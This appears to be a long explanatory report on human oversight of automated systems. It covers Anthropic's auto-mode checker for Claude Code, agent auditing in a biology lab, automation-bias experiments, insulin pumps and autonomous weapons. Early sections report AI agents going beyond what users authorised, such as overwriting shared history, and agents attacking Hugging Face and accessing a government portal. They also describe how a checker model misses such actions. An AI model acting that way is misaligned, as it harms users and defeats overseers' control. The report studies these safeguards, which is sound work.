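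Anthropic gave most approvals to software. In "auto mode", edits inside the project folder go through unchecked because the user can review and reverse them with version control. A second AI model checks riskier calls and blocks those it considers destructive, irreversible or outside what the user asked for. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a call. After a block, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness prompts a person for a decision.

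This checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

The checker did less well on real cases. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history.

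Anthropic's checker could have caught more dangerous actions if the company had accepted more false alarms. Its fast first stage missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions but also blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower second stage cut the false alarms to about 0.4% of ordinary calls but let more dangerous actions through. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

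Users would review an agent's actions more carefully if they had to approve fewer of them. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about the earlier study, 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, a user who approves 1,000 actions one by one sees eight that nobody can undo. A harness that required approval only for those eight would give the user a reason to read each prompt, but something has to identify them correctly. A simple rule can sometimes do this. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for his own code but personally reviews anything that affects other teams.

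### Three kinds of oversight in a biology laboratory

Fewer prompts would not help a user who can't tell whether the agent has done the work properly. Passi and Singh studied this problem for Data & Society, a research institute, by observing a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory's team gives coding agents ordinary research tasks and examines whether scientists would accept how the agents did them. Passi and Singh distinguish between auditing an agent after it has finished, monitoring it while it works, and steering it beforehand.

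In one task, the agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the numbers fell within the accepted range. The agent would have passed a check of the result alone, and the team found the mistake only by going back through its steps.

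This kind of auditing takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The records of longer tasks are also scattered across plans, tool calls and memory.

A researcher called Ryo demonstrated a quick way to monitor an agent's analysis of how flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so of two lines on a graph, one should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds, whereas the user may learn very little from a scrolling log of everything the agent does. But the graph can look right when the analysis is wrong. Some programming languages number the first item zero and others number it one,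 and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame without visibly changing the graph.

Steering covers the instructions and limits that people set before the agent starts. The team argued over how detailed the instructions should be. Short instructions left the agent to guess at the method, while long ones could "smuggle a solution" into the task, as the project's supervisor put it, and required a scientist to think of every important detail in advance. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions and cost more to run with the long ones. The supervisor's worry matters less outside a test, since a scientist who wants a correct answer has no reason to withhold help. But writing everything down still takes effort, and at some point that effort cancels the benefit of delegating.

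The study's strongest evidence is about auditing. The team did not watch its agents continuously, so the walking example shows what a useful monitoring cue might look like but not whether a person would catch an error in time. The evidence also comes from one laboratory whose tasks anyone can rerun. The mistake with the flies would become hard to reverse only when somebody published the result, so an audit before publication can still prevent that harm. Engineers can create the same opportunity elsewhere by putting a pause between an agent's work and its effects.

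### Making actions reversible, or making them wait

Engineers have several ways to do this:

- Narrow permissions remove the dangerous action altogether, as when Replit barred its agent from changing live data. They work even if nobody is watching, but a person must then do the forbidden tasks.
- Staging lets the agent work on a copy. A person inspects the result before anyone applies it to the real system, and will miss errors that the copy does not reveal.
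- Backups let people restore an earlier state. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that include code, files, the conversation with the agent and connected databases. Restoring one also discards any good work done since, and it can't recall an email.
- Delayed sending holds a message or payment for a set time, during which the user can cancel it. This creates a veto window, which is useless if the user is asleep.

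An approval gate before an irreversible step leaves the agent idle until the user answers, unless the harness holds only the steps that depend on the unapproved action, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes. Suppose a conference organiser asks an agent to deal with a change of venue, with invented times for each step:

| Step | Time | Can the organiser undo it? | Does it depend on sending the email? |
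|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the list of attendees | 1 minute | Nothing to undo | No |
| 2. Draft an email about the new venue | 2 minutes | Yes | No |
| 3. Send it to 400 people | 1 minute | No | It is the email |
| 4. Redraw the seating plan | 15 minutes | Yes | No |
| 5. List the addresses that bounced | 5 minutes | Yes | Yes |

The agent asks for approval before step 3, and the organiser replies 20 minutes later. If the agent stops while it waits, the whole job takes 44 minutes. If it holds only steps 3 and 5, it redraws the seating plan in the meantime and finishes in 29 minutes. The organiser has just as long to read the email in both cases, and gets one prompt instead of five. Saving 15 minutes also makes it less tempting to switch the prompts off.

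If the organiser replies that the venue is wrong, the new seating plan is useless but can easily be deleted. The arrangement would fail if step 4 ordered 400 non-refundable lunches for the new venue. A harness that checked only the sequence of steps would let this purchase proceed, because it does not need the email to go out first. But the purchase relies on the same unconfirmed venue and is as hard to reverse as the email. The harness should therefore hold every irreversible step for approval, along with any step whose mistakes would be expensive to correct.

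### Finding out too late

Backups and cancellation periods help only if somebody notices the mistake before those safeguards expire. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July 2026, and OpenAI attributed the attack to them on 20 July. In another case, an agent accessed an Australian government portal in June, but this became known only in August.

When a user removes a whole production database, Replit keeps it recoverable for seven days and then deletes it permanently. That is long enough for a user who notices the same afternoon, as Lemkin might have done with his missing records. An organisation that took nine days to notice, as long as it took to attribute the July attack after it started, would have nothing left to restore. Keeping copies for longer costs money and may conflict with duties to delete personal data. A cheaper precaution is to send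 the user a daily list of the agent's irreversible actions and deletions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, about eight would be irreversible at the 0.8% rate, few enough to read even for someone who would never open the full log.

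## Experiments on AI advice under time pressure

In several of these cases, people accepted a machine's result after only seconds of thought. A common explanation is that people in a hurry defer to machines. Experimenters can test this by giving two groups the same AI advice, some of it wrong, and setting a deadline for only one of them.

Time pressure may make people defer more to AI because of anchoring, the pull that the first answer they see has on their final judgement. If they start from the AI's answer and adjust it using their own knowledge, a deadline may cut the adjustment short. But weighing advice also takes time, so someone in a hurry may ignore it and go with their own first impression. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Rice and colleagues (2008), who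 found that time pressure made people depend more on automation, and by Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found the opposite.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests work reliably only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. For one common method, the threshold is 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample below that threshold, the test may miss a mutation and mislead the doctors who choose the treatment.

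Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds for half of the images. The AI, a real program, was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. Of these cases, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without it. In another 29 cases, correct advice corrected a participant's mistake. The AI also reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

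The countdown therefore did not make these reversals more frequent, but the errors in them were larger. The final estimates were wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. A possible reason is that hurried participants moved closer to the AI's figure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a longer analysis of the same experiment, measure this as

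reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − own|)

where "own" is the estimate the participant made alone. A score of 0 means that the participant kept this estimate, and 1 means that the participant adopted the AI's. Suppose that a sample contains 20% tumour cells, a pathologist working alone estimates 20%, and the AI suggests 40%:

| Final estimate | Reliance | Error in percentage points | Wrong side of 25%? |
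|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 ÷ (20 + 0) = 0 | 0 | No |
| 30% | 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5 | 10 | Yes |
| 34% | 14 ÷ (6 + 14) = 0.7 | 14 | Yes |
| 40% | 20 ÷ (0 + 20) = 1 | 20 | Yes |
| 10% | 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25 | 10 | No |

A pathologist who answers 34% instead of 30% relies more on the AI and makes a larger error, but both answers count equally as one overturned judgement. In the experiment, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

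The pathologist in the last row of the table moved away from the advice and still scored 0.25, because the measure gives a score above zero to anyone whose two estimates differ, even if they ignored the AI. Participants made the two estimates two weeks apart, and no comparison group repeated the task without AI, so ordinary inconsistency probably accounts for part of the score. If time pressure makes people more erratic, it could raise the score without making them defer more to the AI. In a regression that predicts the final estimate from the participant's own first estimate and the AI's, the weight on the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, but erratic first estimates could affect this result too.

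The finding about larger errors is weaker because it rests on only 19 cases in each condition, and the researchers did not test it statistically. Assuming the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +21 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. By a similar calculation, the countdown could have raised or lowered the rate of overturned judgements by about four percentage points, even though the counts were equal. The denominator of the 7% figure also includes estimates for which the AI was right, so participants must have adopted wrong advice in more than 7% of the cases where they received it.

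Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used the same 28 people to study what happens when the AI repeats a participant's mistake. Participants followed the AI more closely when it agreed with their earlier wrong estimate, but this tendency was weaker under the countdown. Hurried experts may therefore have relied on the AI more while paying less attention to whether it agreed with them.

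### Advice before or after a first judgement

A designer who cannot give people more time can still choose when the AI's advice appears. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this timing in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online participants solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. The rules and symptoms were on the screen, so anyone could work out the answer. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

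In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Some saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, while others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Other groups received no advice or a mixture. Half the participants had on-screen timers, including one showing a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle. The table shows average results for the groups that always received advice. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point in the accuracy score, and "poor advice" includes recommendations of both inferior and wrong medicines.

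| Timers and order | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, advice first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

When timed, people who saw the AI's advice before answering followed poor advice significantly more often than those who answered first, but they were much faster and almost as accurate. Swaroop and colleagues therefore consider it better to show the advice first under time pressure. Without timers, neither order had a clear advantage.

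The conclusion makes sense if speed is valuable and mistakes do little harm. At these rates, a person who sees the advice first completes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earns roughly 22 points, compared with 22 puzzles and 17 points for someone who answers first. But people who see the advice first would follow about 24 poor recommendations in every 100 puzzles, compared with 18 for those who answer first. If each of those six extra mistakes were irreversible, an organisation might prefer to have people answer first, even though it is slower. This would still add fewer than six correct answers per 100 puzzles, because someone who rejects a poor recommendation may choose another wrong medicine.

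The best order may also depend on the person. Participants who followed a lot of poor advice in the first half of the session tended to do so again in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised this group's accuracy from 55% to 70%. The other participants were slower and no more accurate when they answered first. An employer could use a short test with known answers to identify staff who should answer first.

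An earlier experiment with 159 people had less clear results. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and the timers did not make people significantly more likely to follow poor advice when the advice came first. But people who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it disappeared. If this also happens at work, an overseer who gets used to deciding in seconds may continue to do so when there is plenty of time.

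Participants could keep working after the 60 seconds ran out, when the timer's numbers turned red. Even so, the researchers describe the time pressure as fairly strong, and people worked much faster with the timers. As the researchers acknowledge, the puzzles were unfamiliar and had no serious consequences. Doctors or soldiers might therefore behave differently.

The timing of the advice may explain some of the conflicting results. In Rosbach's assisted round, participants saw the AI's figure together with the image, and a countdown increased their reliance on it. Swaroop and colleagues also cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before seeing the advice, and shortening the time for reconsidering usually made them rely on the AI less. A shorter deadline gives people less chance to move away from the answer they start with, whether it is the AI's or their own.

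### Deference without a deadline

People can also defer heavily when nobody is rushing them. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 135 people decided whether to fire missiles in a simulated drone mission. On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot, either physically present or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

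When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases and their decision about whether to fire in 62%. Their first identifications were right 72% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance. The robot's physical presence made no difference. In a second experiment with virtual robots, people again reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed, and they trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike.

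The images went by quickly, but participants had as long as they wanted to decide. Extra time could not help them much because they could no longer see the symbol. Their confidence averaged 49 out of 100 for the answers they reversed and 66 for the answers they kept. The robot had told them that it was programmed to process images but could make mistakes, and they got no feedback that could have shown them its advice was random. Changing an uncertain answer would have been reasonable if the robot had been good at the task. The experiment therefore shows that people readily assume a machine has an ability it has not demonstrated, but it does not show that they ignore evidence of its failures.

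### Cadets, the public and a label that meant nothing

Soldiers might resist wrong advice better than civilians because of their training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Like the cadets, the members of the public were 25 or under and had attended university. Everyone had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy.

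Participants completed five practice rounds without a time limit, then ten rounds with limits of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

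In the five easier rounds, where participants could see everything they needed, cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. The denominators include rounds in which the AI was right. A regression limited to rounds with wrong AI advice predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to their own answer. The regression still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people gained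 experience with AI in between. A stronger test would randomly assign half of a group of cadets to training and compare them with the rest.

Cadets changed their answer more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Neither description significantly affected the public.

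Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets adjust their trust sensibly, which would be true if the description were accurate. But the researchers randomised whether advice was right, so the description contained no information, and the cadets gave more weight to an adviser that was no better. In the field, a supplier's exaggerated claims about testing could mislead them in the same way.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably too high because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the number of rounds in their calculation roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

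### Alarms that draw attention to the wrong place

Advice can cause a mistake even if the person correctly rejects it. At airports, software marks parts of an X-ray image that might contain explosives, and a screener checks the rest of the bag for other weapons. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners and analysed results from 99. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in images of 534 bags, with 15 seconds per image, a limit many airports use.

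The simulated detector found 75% of the bombs and gave the same number of mistaken alarms in each of three groups. In one group, all the mistaken alarms were false alarms on harmless bags. In another, they were all misleading cues, which marked a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere in it. The third group had half of each.

Screeners in both groups with misleading cues had a miss rate for knives about eight percentage points higher than those who had only false alarms. They recognised many of the misleading cues as mistakes, so they had not simply believed the software. The researchers suggest that the cue may have made them stop searching too early. Misleading cues had a less clear effect on the detection of guns, which are easier to spot.

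The screeners were much better at catching the detector's misses. Screeners in all three groups found 90–93% of the bombs, including at least ten of the 16 that the detector had missed. They had experience with such images and knew the detector's hit and false-alarm rates. Bombs also appeared in 12% of the images, which gave them good reason to keep looking. Prohibited items are much rarer in real baggage, and the researchers expect misleading cues to do more damage there.

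All three groups had the same 15 seconds, so the experiment cannot show whether a deadline makes misleading cues more harmful. The limit may not have felt short, because screeners typically took about 3.4 seconds to respond to a bag with a bomb. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag that triggers an alarm to a second search, whatever the first screener thinks. This default is safe because an unnecessary search delays one passenger, while a missed weapon may reach the aircraft.

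### Why the results differ

Only two of these research groups compared people with and without time pressure:

| Study | Time limit | Comparison with no limit | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds | Yes | Overturned correct judgements in 7% of all estimates, with or without the limit |
| Swaroop and colleagues, main experiment | 60 seconds recommended | Yes | With advice first, people followed 59% of poor advice with timers and 41% without |
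| Kahn and colleagues | 7 or 10 seconds | No | Cadets switched to it in about 8% of rounds with wrong advice, the public in about 18% |
| Holbrook and colleagues | None for the decision | No | People reversed 58% of identifications when random advice disagreed |
| Huegli and colleagues | 15 seconds | No | Misleading cues made screeners miss about 8 percentage points more knives |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the groups by how much they deferred. For example, Holbrook's figure covers only disagreements, while Rosbach's covers all estimates, including those where the AI was right.

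In both direct tests, time pressure strengthened the influence of advice that people saw from the start. The results differ on whether it makes people adopt bad advice more often. One explanation is that Rosbach's participants were experts and Swaroop's were not. Among Rosbach's pathologists, those with more years of experience relied less on the AI. Another is that Rosbach's experiment was too small to detect a modest increase. The tests also measured the adoption of bad advice differently. In Rosbach's, an estimate could move a long way towards the AI's figure without crossing the 25% threshold, whereas in Swaroop's alien puzzles each answer either matched the poor advice or did not.

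Being able to check the advice may matter as much as having time to decide. Kahn's participants could compare the aircraft with a guide in the easier rounds, and they adopted relatively little wrong advice despite having ten seconds or less. Holbrook's participants could deliberate for as long as they liked but had no evidence to consult, and they usually gave in to the advice. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it fits the Tornado shooting, in which the Patriot crew had a minute but could make little use of it without better communications. An organisation that gives overseers ten more seconds should therefore also give them evidence to check the advice against.

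Time pressure in these experiments also differs from time pressure at work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually hurry because many samples are waiting, not because each sample has a time limit. A person with a queue can spend longer on a difficult case and less on an easy one, which a fixed limit per case prevents. But a queue can last all day, and none of these experiments measured how people's reliance on AI changes over a whole shift.

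### An experiment on irreversible decisions

Participants in all these studies knew that their mistakes would not do permanent harm, though Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the stakes feel real. According to *Study*, a news article from their university, UC Merced, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and urged them to treat the simulation as real. Participants reported taking their decisions seriously.

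None of these studies varied whether a decision could be reversed, so they can't show how irreversibility changes people's reliance on AI. People might check more carefully when they know a mistake can't be undone. They might also follow the AI more, to avoid bearing the responsibility alone.

In Holbrook's results, participants who had first identified a target as civilian were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified it as an enemy. Participants were therefore more reluctant to move towards killing than away from it. That could reflect caution about an act that nobody can undo. It could also reflect the fact that most people think killing a civilian is worse than letting an enemy escape, even if both are permanent.

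A better experiment would have to separate finality from the size of the loss. Suppose participants check X-ray images with the help of an AI system, and every mistake costs a charity real money. On each image, one of three rules applies, and participants know which:

| Rule | Loss from a mistake | Later review | Average loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | €1 | Finds 80% of mistakes and returns 90% of the money | €0.28 |
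| Final, same initial loss | €1 | None | €1 |
| Final, same average loss | €0.28 | None | €0.28 |

The review uses the same rates as the worked example in the first section. Comparing only the reversible rule with the final €1 rule would confuse finality with cost, because the average loss is also larger when nobody can recover the money. The final €0.28 rule avoids this by keeping the average loss the same as under the reversible rule. If people follow wrong advice equally often under these two rules, they are responding to the average loss and not to finality. If they follow it less often under the final €0.28 rule, finality itself makes them more careful.

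Half of the participants would have ten seconds per image and the other half would have no limit. The two conditions should use separate groups because Swaroop's participants kept hurrying after the timers were removed. Everyone would judge the images without AI in an earlier session, so that researchers could tell when advice had changed an answer. A comparison group would work without AI in both sessions, to measure how often people change their answers without advice, which complicates Rosbach's results. If knowing that a decision is final makes people more careful only when they have time, the two €0.28 rules would produce different behaviour in the group with no limit but not in the group with ten seconds.

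The experiment would have to be fairly large. Researchers would need about 680 judgements with wrong advice under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in how often people adopt that advice. If each person made ten such judgements, that would require 68 people, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to be similar. Testing whether time pressure changes the effect of finality by the same five points would require about twice as many judgements. By comparison, Rosbach's experiment had 280 assisted estimates in each time condition, including those with good advice.

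Losing a charity's money is still far less serious than killing someone. Virtual reality could make the consequences more vivid. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* describes a testbed that Holbrook's group built to study trust in robots during life-or-death emergencies. But even in a convincing simulation, participants would still know they are in an experiment.

Airports could get around this problem. Many already insert stored images of weapons into X-rays of real bags during normal shifts, and screeners can't tell whether a weapon is real until they respond. On randomly chosen days, managers could add a second check of every bag before boarding and tell the screeners about it. Mistakes at the first check could then be corrected on those days, but would be much harder to correct on the others. Security on the other days would stay the same. If screeners missed more of the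 inserted weapons when they knew a colleague would look again, managers could compare the additional misses with the number of weapons the second check caught.

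## Limits set in advance and forced delays

When an overseer has too little time to judge each action, an organisation can either decide beforehand what the system may do and then let it act, or make the system wait while a person thinks. Automated insulin delivery is a good example of limits set in advance, because many people use it every day and researchers have tested it in randomised trials.

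### How an insulin pump stays within its limits

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body. Too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and too much can cause seizures or loss of consciousness. Nobody can remove insulin once a pump has delivered it, although sugar can counteract an excess if the person gets it in time.

The automated system controls the background dose:

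1. A sensor worn on the skin estimates glucose and sends the reading to the pump.
2. Every five minutes, software compares the current and predicted readings with a preset target and adjusts the dose.
3. Limits set in advance cap the dose, and the software can suspend delivery if glucose is too low.
4. An alarm sounds if glucose goes above or below chosen levels.

Before a meal, the user estimates the carbohydrates and starts an extra dose of insulin, so the meal dose requires the user's approval. Requiring approval for the background dose as well would wake the user 96 times in an eight-hour night.

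Jendle, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, randomly assigned 252 children and adults to an automated system or to several injections a day for six months. Among the 142 who started with fairly good glucose control, those with the automated system spent about 70 fewer minutes a day (4.8 percentage points) below 70 mg/dL, the trial's threshold for low glucose. Among the other 110, HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over recent months, fell by 1.4 percentage points with the automated system and 0.6 with injections.

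Emergencies were too rare to compare between the groups. In about 60 patient-years per group, there was roughly one episode of severe low glucose with the automated system (1.82 per 100 patient-years) and two cases of ketoacidosis with injections (3.52 per 100 patient-years). The researchers included staff of Medtronic, which makes the pumps. Some people in the injection group had no continuous sensor, so part of the benefit may have come from seeing the readings and not from the automatic dosing.

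The pump is controllable because it acts in small steps and gets a new reading before each one. The largest excess it can deliver is

maximum excess per step × number of steps before delivery stops

Suppose an insulin pump can give at most 0.1 units too much every five minutes, and falling glucose makes it stop after 40 minutes. The total excess is at most 0.8 units. Someone who injects six extra units by mistake gets the whole excess at once. Small doses can still be dangerous because insulin keeps working for hours, so the software also has to track how much insulin from earlier doses is still active.

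A missile strike does all its damage in one step, so the commander can use what he or she learns from it only in later strikes. Even then, the wreckage of a building may not show who was inside. Officers can sometimes take smaller steps first. Before firing at an approaching boat, for example, a warship's crew can radio it, then fire a warning shot, and see whether it turns away.

### When the sensor is wrong

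Frequent readings help only if they are accurate. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* (2026) concerns Abbott sensors that showed glucose as lower than it was. Users who trusted them might skip insulin or eat too much. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The FDA does not say that automated pumps were involved, but a pump that received such readings would probably also give too little insulin.

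Falsely high readings are dangerous too. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) reported an earlier recall of Abbott sensors that could produce them. A pump receiving such readings might keep adding insulin up to its cap while the user's glucose fell.

Suspending insulin delivery is a safe default only for a limited time, since a person without insulin eventually becomes ill. In a review of trials with young people, *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, seven of the eight cases of ketoacidosis were among users of automated systems, but eight cases are too few to estimate the risk reliably. Another review, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, attributes the cases in its trials to failures of the insulin tubing or to people not using the device as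 instructed, rather than to the algorithm. A cap on the dose does not protect against ketoacidosis caused by blocked tubing.

Users can protect themselves because they have evidence that does not come from the sensor. They may feel shaky or sweaty, and they can check their glucose with a finger-prick test, which the FDA advises whenever the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable way to check its screen.

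Gaube and colleagues apply their oversight layers to these systems. In the real-time layer, the patient, a parent or a school nurse watches the readings and can override a dose, change the target temporarily or switch off the automation. These overseers may tire of frequent alarms, or trust the device over the patient's symptoms. In the systemic layer, clinicians review the records, usually every three months, and adjust the settings, while manufacturers update the software.

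If a clinician chooses the wrong setting, the pump can give too much or too little insulin for a long time. It makes 288 adjustments a day, or about 26,000 between quarterly reviews. Each is small, but all of them would be based on the wrong setting unless the patient noticed the mistake before the next review.

### Santoro's case against last-second overrides

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues for setting limits in advance in war in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He thinks a human override is least reliable when lives are at stake, which is when many people think it matters most. People in combat are tired and frightened, have incomplete information and cannot undo a mistake, whereas people managing traffic can usually see errors and revisit decisions.

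Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. They have to judge from its movements, the time of day and what is nearby whether it is carrying explosives or groceries. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that if the soldier is relying on intuition formed under stress, that intuition is a poor basis for killing someone.

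Any rule for attacking vans will sometimes miss a real threat and sometimes kill innocent people, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Santoro wants political and military leaders to choose the balance beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement. He gives no formula, but a standard one from decision theory illustrates the choice. If *p* is the probability that the van is a threat, *W* the harm of a wrong strike and *M* the harm of a missed threat, striking causes less expected harm only when

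*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

The threshold for striking is 90% if a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed threat, and 95% if it is 19 times as bad. Two officers who chose their own weights could therefore make different decisions about the same van when the probability that it is a threat is 94%. Santoro is right that the decision should not depend on who is on duty.

The captains of two American warships that tracked Iran Air Flight 655 reached opposite conclusions from the same radar data, which supports part of his argument. But the case also shows that a ban on overrides could lead to deaths, since an override by someone who judged like the captain who held fire would have saved 290 people.

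Santoro's objection applies to an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses", but operators sometimes know more. If a patrol radios that a van belongs to the local clinic, a soldier can understand the message at once, while the targeting software may have no way to receive it. An override based on such information is much more valuable than one based on the same data the software used.

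Critics also object that combat is too varied for any model to cover. Santoro replies that if a situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data, a single stressed person is unlikely to do better. This argument is persuasive when somebody must choose immediately between two dangerous actions. When waiting is safe, however, the person only has to notice that something is odd and hold fire, which doesn't require classifying the van better than the model does. Engineers could program the system to do the same, but it may misread an unfamiliar scene with high confidence.

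He would keep people on the battlefield. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, and step in then. This may be easier than judging each target, but they can step in too late to save the first victims. Suppose a system's error rate rises from 2% to 10% and operators shut it down after the third wrong strike. On average, it will have carried out 30 strikes by then, even if they learn of each mistake immediately. They could react sooner by watching for early signs, such as a sudden doubling of targets.

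### Weapons that nobody supervises in flight

Santoro keeps an operator watching the system. Wood (2026) goes further in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, arguing that an army can permissibly use weapons that select and attack targets even if nobody can guide or stop them after launch. He says people still control such a weapon if they restrict it so that it carries out their intentions. He calls this a "will-extending" system and compares it to a thermostat, which regulates a room's temperature without its owner approving every change.

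Wood illustrates this with an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. A responsible commander would therefore keep it away from building sites, or use it on farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks might be. The weapon's design also limits where and when it can attack. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city 50 miles away, and engineers can program it to switch itself off after an hour.

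Such limits can greatly reduce the danger. Suppose farm vehicles cross a valley 30 times in each 12-hour day but once in 20 nights. A weapon active for one hour would encounter an average of 2.5 vehicles in the daytime and about 0.004 at night, roughly 600 times fewer.

The main opposing view is that a person should control each individual attack. Wood quotes Human Rights Watch as taking this view, and calls such requirements a ban in disguise because they would also rule out missile defences that react too fast for human approval. He notes that armies already use anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and missiles that need no guidance after launch. Schraagen (2024) similarly argues that limiting a system's autonomy makes meaningful human control possible.

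Wood's comparison with existing weapons shows that control need not always continue until impact, but it does not show that control that ends earlier is enough. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun but is using it negligently. By that standard, a careless commander could have meaningful control of an autonomous weapon and still kill many civilians. Wood's argument therefore also depends on commanders knowing the weapon's weaknesses and responding sensibly to them.

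Wood assumes that the people who develop and use these weapons act in good faith, because rules cannot help if everyone ignores them. This is fair when arguing about whether such weapons could ever be acceptable, but a government deciding whether to allow them has to consider commanders under pressure to widen the limits, as Israeli officers said happened with Lavender's threshold on days without enough targets. Wood also excludes systems that keep learning during use, since their behaviour could move away from what the commander approved.

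### When the limits do not fit

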